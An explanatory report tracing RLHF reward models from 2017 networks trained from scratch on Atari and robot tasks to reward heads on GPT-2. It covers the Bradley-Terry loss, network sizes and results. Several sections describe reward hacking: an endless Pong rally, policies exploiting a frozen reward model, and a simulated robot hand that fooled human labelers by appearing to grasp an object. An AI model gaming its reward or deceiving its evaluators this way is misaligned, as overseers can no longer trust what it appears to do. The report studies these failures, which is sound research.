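# From reward networks trained from scratch to reward heads on pretrained language models

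## What is a learned reward, and what is a reward head?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. A neural network called the reward model learns from those judgements to score any piece of behaviour. A second network, the policy, produces the behaviour, such as playing a game or writing text, and is trained to get high scores. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), RLHF began with problems that are hard to specify and became famous through ChatGPT.

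A learned reward is the score that a reward model outputs. In 2017, the reward model was a network that started from random weights and was trained only on its own task. In 2022, it was a large language model with its word-predicting output layer replaced by a small layer that outputs a single number. This small layer is called the reward head.

### Policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. In a boat-racing video game, for example, the policy receives the picture on the screen at each moment and picks an action, such as steering left or speeding up, and the game awards points. The training algorithm has the policy play many races and adjusts the policy's weights to make actions that led to more points more likely, without being given the correct moves. Because a choice can affect points much later (a bad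 line into one bend can lose the race three bends later), the algorithm has to work with the total over a whole run.

Writing can be described the same way, though a little less naturally. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to summarize Reddit posts. The policy was a language model that wrote one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token was an action. The reward was a single number for the whole summary, given only at the end.

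Unlike the boat game, summarization has no built-in score. In one post used by Stiennon and colleagues, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date, a bicycle ride to the beach. One summary mentions the cycling and his nerves, and another leaves both out. A reader can tell in seconds which is better, but would struggle to write down the rule behind the choice. The standard formula for scoring summaries, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference. Stiennon and colleagues regard it as a rough proxy for quality, and cite earlier criticism that it tracks human judgement poorly.

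Physical tasks have the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to express "the egg is scrambled" in those terms. Demonstrations can replace a formula on some tasks, but a person can hardly demonstrate a movement for a machine with many joints and a body unlike a human one. People can still recognise the result they want.

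Having a person watch and give the reward directly is too expensive, because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues asked people about a small fraction of the behaviour, fitted a reward model to their answers and used it to score the rest. They asked which of two clips was better because people found comparisons easier than absolute scores in some domains. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had the same problem with text, as people in early experiments could not give consistent, fine-grained scores.

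### From a comparison to a loss

A comparison is not a number, though, and the policy needs a number. The bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give every item a positive strength p, and suppose that A wins against B with probability

P(A over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

so that an item with three times its rival's strength wins three times in four. A network's output can be any number, negative ones included, so it helps to write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives

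P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

A probability suits the data better than a fixed rule because people disagree. On a subset of the summary comparisons, researchers on Stiennon's team agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

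To fit the scores, Lambert follows the usual route of maximum likelihood: choose the network's weights so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. Taking logarithms turns a product over all the comparisons into a sum, and flipping the sign turns it into something to minimise. For one comparison,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

or, in words, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human's choice. A gap of 1 in favour of the chosen output means a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. If the gap widens to 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

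| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability of the human's choice | Loss | Strength of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The last column, one minus the probability, is the factor that scales how strongly each comparison pushes the two scores apart during training. The push is larger when the model has ranked the pair the wrong way round than when the two scores are close, and it fades to almost nothing once the model is confidently correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to models that answer in a single pass, describes the push, not quite accurately, as largest when the scores are close.

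The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 3 and 2 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 103 and 102, because the extra hundred cancels in the subtraction. Doubling both scores does change the probability, because the gap grows from 1 to 2. For text, the added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, since people only compare answers to the same prompt. So if an answer about cooking scores 2 and an answer about tax law scores 1, that is no evidence that the cooking answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on fresh pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects instead of its raw scores.

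Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward, so researchers set it themselves. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to zero mean and a constant spread, and Ziegler and colleagues to mean 0 and variance 1. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did the same with answers written by their human labellers.

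The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one scale underlies every judgement. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because each pair draws attention to a different quality, no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats the model as a local approximation to a more complicated process.

### Pretraining, tokens and hidden states

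The mathematics so far applies to any kind of network that produces r. In language work, the network almost always starts as a pretrained language model. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) set out the recipe that later reward models build on.

Pretraining starts with a large body of text, which software splits into tokens. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. Radford's team used more than 7,000 unpublished books. Fine-tuning then continues training from the pretrained weights on a much smaller set of labelled examples for a particular task.

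The network represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. Each layer updates that list using the lists of the tokens before it. The version of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model) that Ziegler's team used has 36 layers and 1,280 numbers in each list. A matrix called the unembedding layer converts the final list into one score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probability of each token coming next. The next token may depend on the grammar, topic or tone of everything before it, so a model that predicts well has a lot of information about the text in its final hidden state.

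A model can predict text well without giving a good answer. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong pretrained model, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar, as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a model further trained with RLHF and other methods, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

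Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired output, closes part of this gap. But it still trains the model to imitate text, and Stiennon and colleagues point out that the imitation loss doesn't distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong one of two synonyms. Human comparisons can capture this difference.

### How to build a reward head

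To build a reward model, researchers take a pretrained model, usually one that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and replace its unembedding layer with a much smaller layer. The rest of the model is called the backbone. The new layer has a list of weights w, as long as the hidden state, and a single extra number b, the bias. The weights start out random.

To score an answer, run the prompt and the answer through the backbone together and take the final hidden state h at the last token. That position is the natural one to read, because each token's hidden state draws only on what came before it, and so only the last one can reflect the entire text. Then compute

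r = w·h + b

which means: multiply each number in h by the matching weight, add up the products, and add b. With a toy hidden state of three numbers, h = (0.5, −1, 2), weights w = (0.4, 0.1, 0.3) and b = 0.1, the score is 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose a rival answer to the same prompt produces h = (1, 1, −1). Its score is 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.3. The gap is 0.5, so the model gives the first answer a 62% chance of winning. If the human did choose it, the loss is 0.47.

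Training repeats this over the whole set of comparisons and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the loss. These updates normally change the backbone as well as the head, so the hidden states also shift towards whatever separates chosen answers from rejected ones. According to Lambert, the most common practice is a single pass through the data, because the model overfits on repeats. Training doesn't change the bias b, because it adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. This makes it convenient for setting the zero point afterwards, and Ouyang and colleagues used a bias to do this.

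On the GPT-2 model above, the head adds 1,281 parameters to a network of 774 million, fewer than two for every million. It can only compute a weighted sum of the backbone's output. The finished model takes in text and outputs only a single number, with no written explanation.

The reward head clearly derives from the linear layer that Radford and colleagues had already added to a language model to classify text. That layer took the last token's final hidden state as input. In one test, the model had to pick the right ending to a short story from two candidates. They ran the story through the network once with each ending and turned the results into probabilities across the two, a calculation with the same form as the Bradley–Terry one. A reward model differs in that its labels mark the ending somebody preferred rather than the correct one.

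### Reward hacking, and the change from 2017 to 2022

Once the reward model is ready, the policy trains against its scores and will drift towards any behaviour that raises them. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well but is not what people wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines it as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward.

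The boat race is a well-known example, in which the boat went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Skalse and colleagues give a smaller one. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning only the attic therefore scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 point against 0), although the owner values it less (1 against 2). They call a proxy hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. If the policy may be any probabilistic mixture of actions, every proxy that does not rank policies exactly as the true reward does is hackable, apart from trivial cases where one of the two rewards is constant. This definition is strict, as they acknowledge, and it does not establish how much harm a limited amount of training would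 do. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padding and flattery among the common forms of reward hacking in language models.

This report explains a change in the network that produces the reward score. In 2017, Christiano's team trained reward models from scratch for Atari games and simulated robots. In 2019, Ziegler's team put a reward head on the pretrained GPT-2. Stiennon's team used larger models in the style of GPT-3 to judge summaries in 2020, and Ouyang's team applied the same design to instructions of almost any kind in 2022.

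## How did the first deep reward networks learn from comparisons alone?

People were training programs with their own judgements well before 2017, on much smaller problems. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had nine people watch a program play Tetris and press one key for approval and another for disapproval. Their method, TAMER, fitted a linear model to predict the key presses, and the program made the move with the highest prediction. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines. Programs that learned from the game's own points had barely started by then, but the best of them reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, used rankings of whole runs, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough to get a toy car up a hill or to find a good dosing policy in a simulated cancer treatment.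 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used pairs of short clips, and their program requested judgements on pairs where its current guesses disagreed. Both 2012 papers used another program in place of the human expert. All three methods used linear formulas over a list of features. Akrour's software built its list by clustering sensor readings, while the other two teams designed theirs.

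Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, kept the short clips and replaced the linear formulas with neural networks. They tried the method on seven Atari games, where the networks received only pixels, and on eight robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

### Three processes at once

Three processes run in parallel, without waiting for one another. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy as it plays, to raise the total of the reward model's scores. Software cuts pairs of short clips from that play and shows them to a person to compare. A third process keeps refitting the reward model to the person's answers. Because the reward changes while the policy is learning from it, the team chose policy-gradient algorithms, which cope fairly well with such changes.

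The policy also starts from random weights, so the early clips show flailing robots and aimless play. On Atari, the team collected 500 comparisons of these clips and trained the reward model on them before the policy began to learn, because a policy that first learns from an untrained network's scores may pick up habits it can't undo. On the robot tasks, a quarter of all the comparisons came from random behaviour. The team then asked for comparisons less often. On Atari, the labelling rate had halved by about five million frames and fallen to roughly a tenth of its initial level by 45 million. The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old data didn't outweigh comparisons of new kinds of behaviour.

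Contractors did most of the labelling. They could choose the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell", and took three to five seconds on an average pair. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and for Atari they had to play the game for five minutes first. The instructions told them to pick the clip in which better things happened and to ignore how the policy had reached that situation, so a clip was not better just because it came from a later level. Ties counted as half a vote for each clip, and "can't tell" responses were discarded.

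The clips lasted one to two seconds, a length the team chose by watching how people worked. When a clip was very short, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The team aimed for the shortest clip for which this was true, because longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame.

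### From a choice between clips to a reward for each moment

The policy needs a reward at every step, but the person only compares two whole clips, without identifying the moment that decided their answer. The reward model therefore scores every step separately. Training adds up the scores within each clip and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the two totals.

An Atari clip has 25 steps. If the reward model scores each step of clip A 0.04 higher than the matching step of clip B, the totals differ by 25 × 0.04 = 1, which means a 0.73 chance that the person prefers A.

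The team made one correction to this probability. People slip, and they slip at some constant rate even when the right answer is obvious, whereas the plain formula makes a wrong answer almost impossible once the gap is large. So they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. A random answer favours A half the time, which gives

0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71

The change has little effect here, but its effect grows with the gap. If a label contradicts the reward model by a gap of 5, the plain loss pushes the two totals with a strength of 0.99, close to the maximum. The corrected loss pushes with a strength of 0.11, so a contractor who hits the wrong arrow key on an easy pair does little harm. The drawback is that a correct label has just as little effect when the reward model is confidently wrong.

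The loss does not determine how a clip's total reward is divided among its 25 steps. If clips in which a laser hits an enemy ship are consistently preferred to clips in which nothing happens, the network will tend to assign the reward to the frames that the preferred clips share, because that is the simplest way to fit all of the comparisons. But the preferred clips also share the frames just before the hit, so the network may well reward those too.

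The reward model had a few thousand labels at most, so it could easily memorise its data. The team trained three reward models for each task, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, and trained the policy on the average of their rescaled scores. They set aside about 37% of the comparisons to test each model and adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on these comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

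The three models also helped choose which pairs people would compare. Software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the winner of every pair, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The idea was that a person's answer would probably add little where all three models agreed. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

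### How large were the networks?

For the robots, each reward model had two layers of 64 units. For Atari, the input was four consecutive frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels and stacked so that movement was visible. The frames passed through four convolutional layers, each with 16 filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image and respond to a local pattern), then through a layer of 64 units to a single output number.

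Christiano and colleagues list the network's layers but don't give a total parameter count. The counts below are calculated from their layer sizes, assuming no padding around the edges of the image, and exclude a few normalisation parameters.

| Layer | Output size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 filters of 7 × 7, moving 3 pixels at a time | 26 × 26 × 16 | 3,152 |
| 16 filters of 5 × 5, moving 2 at a time | 11 × 11 × 16 | 6,416 |
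| 16 filters of 3 × 3, moving 1 at a time | 9 × 9 × 16 | 2,320 |
| 16 filters of 3 × 3, moving 1 at a time | 7 × 7 × 16 | 2,320 |
| 64 units | 64 | 50,240 |
| Output number | 1 | 65 |
| Total | | 64,513 |

That is about 65,000 parameters, though it would be about 215,000 with padding. The GPT-2 model that was later given a reward head has 774 million, about 12,000 times as many as the unpadded network.

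The layer in the table's second-to-last row does the same calculation as a reward head. The 2017 networks therefore already had a reward head, in effect, but it wasn't built on a pretrained network.

### Removing hints about the task

Atari games show the score on the screen, so a network could learn to read it and infer the goal without relying on the comparisons. To test learning from comparisons alone, the team blacked out the score area in all seven games. They also hid the count of remaining enemy ships in BeamRider, a shooting game, and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game.

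Episode endings can also leak information about the task, though less obviously. In the standard robot tasks, an episode stops when the robot falls over. If the reward is positive on most steps, a policy that stays upright collects more of it by lasting longer, even if the reward has nothing to do with standing. The team removed these early endings and added a penalty for falling to the task's true reward, so the policy could learn about it only through the labels. On Atari, they removed the signals that told the policy when a life was lost or the game was over.

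They also removed from the true reward the penalty that standard robot tasks give for using too much force at the joints. A person watching a clip can't see force, so the network couldn't learn that penalty from human labels.

### Results on robots and games

For comparison, the team ran the method with a simulated labeller, a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. They also trained policies directly on the true reward.

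On the robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Human labels were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 simulated labels, the policies did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward later. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, human labels clearly beat simulated ones. The contractors had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and their preferences worked better than the hand-written bonus for standing upright.

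There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. Each curve for human feedback shows a single run, while the others average five, and one of the authors labelled the comparisons for two of the eight tasks. The true rewards were also simple, at most quadratic functions of the robot's positions and speeds, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler method would have been enough for these tasks alone.

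The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human labels per game, the policies improved on most games, usually about as much as with simulated labels or a little less. On Pong and BeamRider, policies trained on simulated labels came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with only 3,300 labels, but on Breakout and Space Invaders they never matched it. On Enduro, the policy trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true reward. Random driving almost never overtakes another car, so the game's score gave the policy almost no reward to learn from at first, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

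With human labels, the policy never got past the first level of Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks. With simulated labels, it eventually did nearly as well as with ordinary training. The team suspected that a second or two of Qbert is confusing to watch. DeepMind's blog post about the work, *Learning through human feedback*, said that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games such as Qbert and Breakout. That seems too harsh for Breakout, since the paper reports scores of 20, or 50 with enough simulated labels.

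The labelling was cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage. They state in the conference abstract that people gave feedback on about 0.1% of the policy's experience, but in another version of the paper they say less than 1%. The second figure fits the Atari experiments better, because 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.55%.

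All of these tasks already had a reward, so they were useful for measuring the method but gave little reason to use it. The team therefore also taught behaviours that had no existing reward. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, using the robot's height, its backward rotation and a few other terms. It worked, but they thought the resulting backflip was much less elegant. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg, and with 1,300, a policy in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars, though changes of scenery confused it. The researchers made all of these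 comparisons themselves, and the evidence for the results is videos because there was no score to check the behaviour against.

### The endless Pong rally

The team then tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them, using only simulated labels. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips for the same number of labels. Predicting comparisons also worked much better on these tasks than predicting numerical scores, whose size varied too much, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

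In the most telling test, the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the beginning of training, and the policy then continued training on that model's rewards. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of strokes.

The problem must have been in the clips rather than the labels, because the simulated labeller makes no mistakes. A beginner at Pong often misses the ball and rarely gets it past the opponent, so early clips presumably show many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model trained on them can learn that a ball going past the policy's own paddle is bad without learning that a ball going past the opponent's paddle is good. The policy can then maximize this incomplete reward by keeping a rally going forever. Christiano and colleagues similarly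 explain that the policy's behaviour shifts during training, so a reward model fitted to the early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. They concluded that people have to keep labelling while the policy learns.

### Adding demonstrations

Continued labelling doesn't help if the policy never does anything worth labelling. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a player must cross a room full of hazards to reach a key before scoring, and random play almost never gets there. Every clip looks equally useless, so the person comparing them has no reason to prefer one. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried to fix this by giving the policy demonstrations of the game.

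An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each of nine games. After the policy had learned to imitate this play, the team cut clips from the policy's behaviour and collected comparisons. Training then repeated three steps for 500 rounds: the policy played 100,000 steps on a fixed reward model, people or a simulated labeller compared new clips, and the reward model trained on all the labels so far. The full schedule used 6,800 labels. In some runs the software also created labels automatically by pairing early clips of the policy with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

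Ibarz and colleagues used only one reward model, with the same layers as the 2017 Atari network. They dropped the method of choosing questions by disagreement among several models because it had slowed training and had not improved on random choice. They also used a different kind of reinforcement learning algorithm, one that estimates the value of each action, which suggests that the approach doesn't depend on a particular algorithm.

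The table gives the tester's average score, the score of a policy trained on the learned reward with simulated and free labels, and the score of the same algorithm trained on the game's real points.

| Game | Expert tester | Learned reward | Real points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
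| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Combining demonstrations with only about 1,000 comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Ibarz and colleagues count the results in Pong and Enduro as superhuman, though the human tester averaged −8 in Pong, which is a losing score. The average Breakout score was also above the tester's, but they don't count it, and results there varied a lot between runs. Demonstrations helped most in games that need exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where comparisons alone made no progress.

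The Seaquest result, 500 points against 12,400, shows a limit of comparisons themselves. The player's submarine has to surface for air, and surfacing with a full load of divers earns far more than shooting fish. But a label only records which clip was better. A reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100, and the reward model can learn the difference only from other pairs that link the two amounts. The policy never learned to surface. The missing game-over signal made this worse, because the extra time spent shooting was worth more than the small penalty at the end of a game.

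### Mistaken labels and mistaken people

In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, runs labelled by human contractors did clearly worse than runs with simulated labels, partly because the contractors were careless. Ibarz and colleagues found mistakes in 5% to 10% of the human labels. They had kept the earlier assumption that 10% of answers are random, which allows for only 5% wrong answers, because half of random answers are right by chance. When they corrupted simulated labels at several rates, error rates like the contractors' did little damage in most games but a good deal in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and few labels therefore carry any information.

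Other failures came from contractors' attempts to help the policy learn. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured clips in which the policy hit the ball, whether or not it scored. The policy sometimes learned to miss the ball because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down every death, which the game does not punish, and the policy became passive. A year earlier, similar human shaping had helped policies stand in Ant and overtake in Enduro. Whether shaping helps seems to depend on whether the rewarded behaviour leads to the goal or lets the policy earn reward without reaching it.

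### Training against a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also reproduced the Pong result in a stricter test. They took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new policy against it from scratch. Although this reward model had learned from a whole run's worth of labels, including clips of skilled play, the new policy did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward climbed while the real score collapsed, because the policy had found behaviour that the frozen network rewarded too highly.

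They trace part of this to timing. The learned rewards matched the real ones well over 1,000 steps and less well over 25. That follows from a loss that sees only clip totals, as a reward model may pay for walking up to a key instead of for picking it up. During normal play the two go together and the totals come out right. A policy that trains hard against the frozen model could learn to walk up, step back and walk up again. (The key is an illustration; the paper describes the loophole only as imprecisely timed rewards.)

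Persistent reward hacking did not occur when people kept labelling. Once the policy used an exploit often, it appeared in the clips, people marked it as worse, and the next update removed the reward for it. Performance dipped temporarily, mostly when labels were noisy. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that a person in the loop prevents reward hacking in Atari games, and the evidence for Atari is good.

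Learning from comparisons depends on the person noticing when the behavior is wrong. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. People were labelling its behavior throughout, and they approved the trick. More labels of the same kind would have reinforced the error in the reward model. The researchers fixed the problem without changing the learning method, by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth.

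Learning from fixed sets of comparisons is still a research problem. In the 2026 conference paper *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues look for the best policy when some of the comparisons come from an old data set that may be biased or cover the wrong behaviour. They consider learned reward models vulnerable to reward hacking and prefer to work directly from noisy comparisons of trajectories.

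### What the network had to go on

These reward models learned only from the labels and the policy's own frames. The labels held little information, since 5,500 of them at roughly one bit each come to less than 700 bytes. There were far more frames, but they showed only situations the policy had already reached.

Ibarz and colleagues pointed out that the policy and the reward model each had to learn even basic vision from scratch, and they looked for shortcuts. Sharing weights between the two networks made training unstable. They also tried small-scale pretraining, reusing layers from a network trained on CIFAR, a collection of tiny labelled photographs. The only benefit was that the reward model needed slightly fewer labels on a few games, probably because photographs of cats and lorries have too little in common with Atari screens.

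The contractors were told in plain English what to look for, which in BeamRider was shooting enemy ships and not getting shot. The reward model could not take text as input, so it had to infer the rule from pixels and a few thousand choices between left and right clips. If none of the clips showed a shot hitting a ship, it could not learn that half of the rule.

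## How was a reward head first put on GPT-2?

A person comparing two clips of BeamRider only has to see whether a shot hit a ship, and a small network can detect that from the pixels. To compare two summaries, a reward model has to read a post of several hundred words well enough to detect, for example, that a summary says the wrong sister apologised.

Radford and colleagues had already measured how much a network learns about language from a task's own labels. They trained the same architecture on eight language tasks, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. The average score was 74.7 with pretraining and 59.9 without it. The largest drop came on a task with about 5,700 examples, rating how close two sentences were in meaning, where the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.82 to 0.31. On MultiNLI, which has hundreds of thousands of examples, the network trained from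 scratch lost only six points. Even the pretrained network did poorly on a yes-or-no task with 2,490 examples, where it was right 56% of the time, compared with 54% for the network trained from scratch.

Datasets of human comparisons usually contain thousands or tens of thousands of labels, and a few thousand are not enough to teach a network to understand text. Ziegler and colleagues therefore started their reward model from GPT-2, which had learned to predict text from a large collection of web pages. Earlier work on translation, summarization and music had already used most of the other parts of their method.

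### Earlier rewards for text

Researchers had been training text generators with reinforcement learning for several years, mostly with a formula as the reward. BLEU, the usual formula for translation, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference, much as ROUGE does for summaries. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) compare this kind of training to playing a game, because the reward is a clearly specified function and the system can try any number of outputs.

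The formulas are poor measures of an individual text's quality. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared them with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles, each rated by five people. The rank correlation between ROUGE and the average rating was between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the version of ROUGE, and the best of the twelve metrics reached only 0.33. For each metric, more than half of the summaries it scored as good were not good according to the raters.

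Kreutzer's team learned a reward from human judgements instead. Sixteen students rated 800 German-to-English translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen compared translations in pairs. A fairly small network then learned to predict these judgements. To stop it from overfitting to so few translations, the team added 90,000 others scored automatically with BLEU, and drew 80% of the training batches from these. The predicted rewards still correlated only weakly, at about 0.22, with a standard measure of translation errors. Training a translation system on them raised its BLEU score from 27.0 to 28.1, whereas unlimited rewards computed from reference translations raised it to 32.5.

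Böhm's team, working at the same time as Ziegler's, used a pretrained network. They ran the article and the summary through BERT, a Google language model that had learned by filling in missing words, and joined the two lists of numbers it produced. They trained a small network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on the combined list. They kept BERT's weights frozen because they thought 2,500 summaries were too few to fine-tune it, and because fine-tuning on long articles would have taken a lot of computing.

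This reward model, trained with a Bradley–Terry loss, reached a correlation of 0.505 with the human ratings. The same design reached only 0.318 and 0.354 with two other encoders, which started from pretrained vectors for single words. BERT's advantage depended on how its output was turned into a score. Böhm and colleagues also tried a formula that rewards a summary for resembling the article's sentences and deducts points for repetition, and there BERT did worst of the three encoders, at 0.325 against 0.370 and 0.396. Apparently a small trained network could use information in BERT's output that a similarity formula couldn't.

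They then trained one summarizer on the learned reward and another on ROUGE. Three people compared the two on 20 articles and rated the first summarizer higher on 75% of them and the second higher on 15%, even though the first had a lower ROUGE score (39.2 against 40.9). The test was small, but the difference in average rating was statistically significant.

Kreutzer and colleagues got better results from ratings than from comparisons, while Böhm's team found that a loss based on comparisons usually worked better than one based on ratings. However, Böhm's team derived its comparisons from the same ratings, so it tested the choice of loss rather than whether to ask people for ratings or comparisons. Ziegler's team started with ratings from 1 to 10 but abandoned them because labelers shifted their scale as the policy's outputs changed, and because the quality checks were easy to fool when most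 scores fell on one or two values. Kreutzer's raters judged a fixed set of translations, so their scale was unlikely to shift in this way.

### The head and its loss

The reward head came from the linear layer that Radford's team had used to choose between two story endings. They used the same design on multiple-choice school exam questions, where a softmax (the exponential of each score divided by the sum of the exponentials) gave each answer a probability.

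Ziegler's labelers did something very similar. They read a text, looked at four outputs and picked the best. Four options make better use of a labeler's time than two, because reading the text is a large part of the work and has to happen only once. If the labeler picks option b, the loss is

loss = −log [ e^(r_b) / (e^(r_0) + e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3)) ]

The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign, and minimising it as printed would lower the chosen output's score. With two options instead of four, the loss becomes the Bradley–Terry loss. When all four scores are equal, each option has a probability of 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. If the chosen output scores 1 and the others 0, its probability is 0.48 and the loss falls to 0.74.

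The head adds 1,281 parameters, about a fiftieth of the roughly 65,000 in the whole Atari reward network. But the head's size is a poor measure of how many parameters training changed, because Ziegler's team also fine-tuned the whole backbone, whereas Böhm's team had kept BERT fixed.

To avoid overfitting, they made a single pass through the labels at a low learning rate. That is 1,875 updates for 60,000 labels in batches of 32, and 625 updates for 5,000 labels in batches of 8.

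In some runs, people kept labelling while the policy learned, and the team trained the reward model 20 times in all. Each time, they started from the pretrained weights with a new random head and made one pass through every label collected so far. If they had continued from the previous version, the model would have trained on the oldest labels 20 times.

The policy was a separate copy of GPT-2. It generated two million outputs during training, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each update small, made the high-scoring ones more likely.

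### The KL penalty

When a policy starts from a good language model, reinforcement learning can overwrite what it learned. Earlier systems that trained on BLEU also started from networks that had learned to imitate text, and *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that reinforcement learning then overwrote the original policy. This does little harm if the reward covers everything that matters, but the paper's own reward clearly didn't. It was a list of rules from a book on composing melodies, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often.

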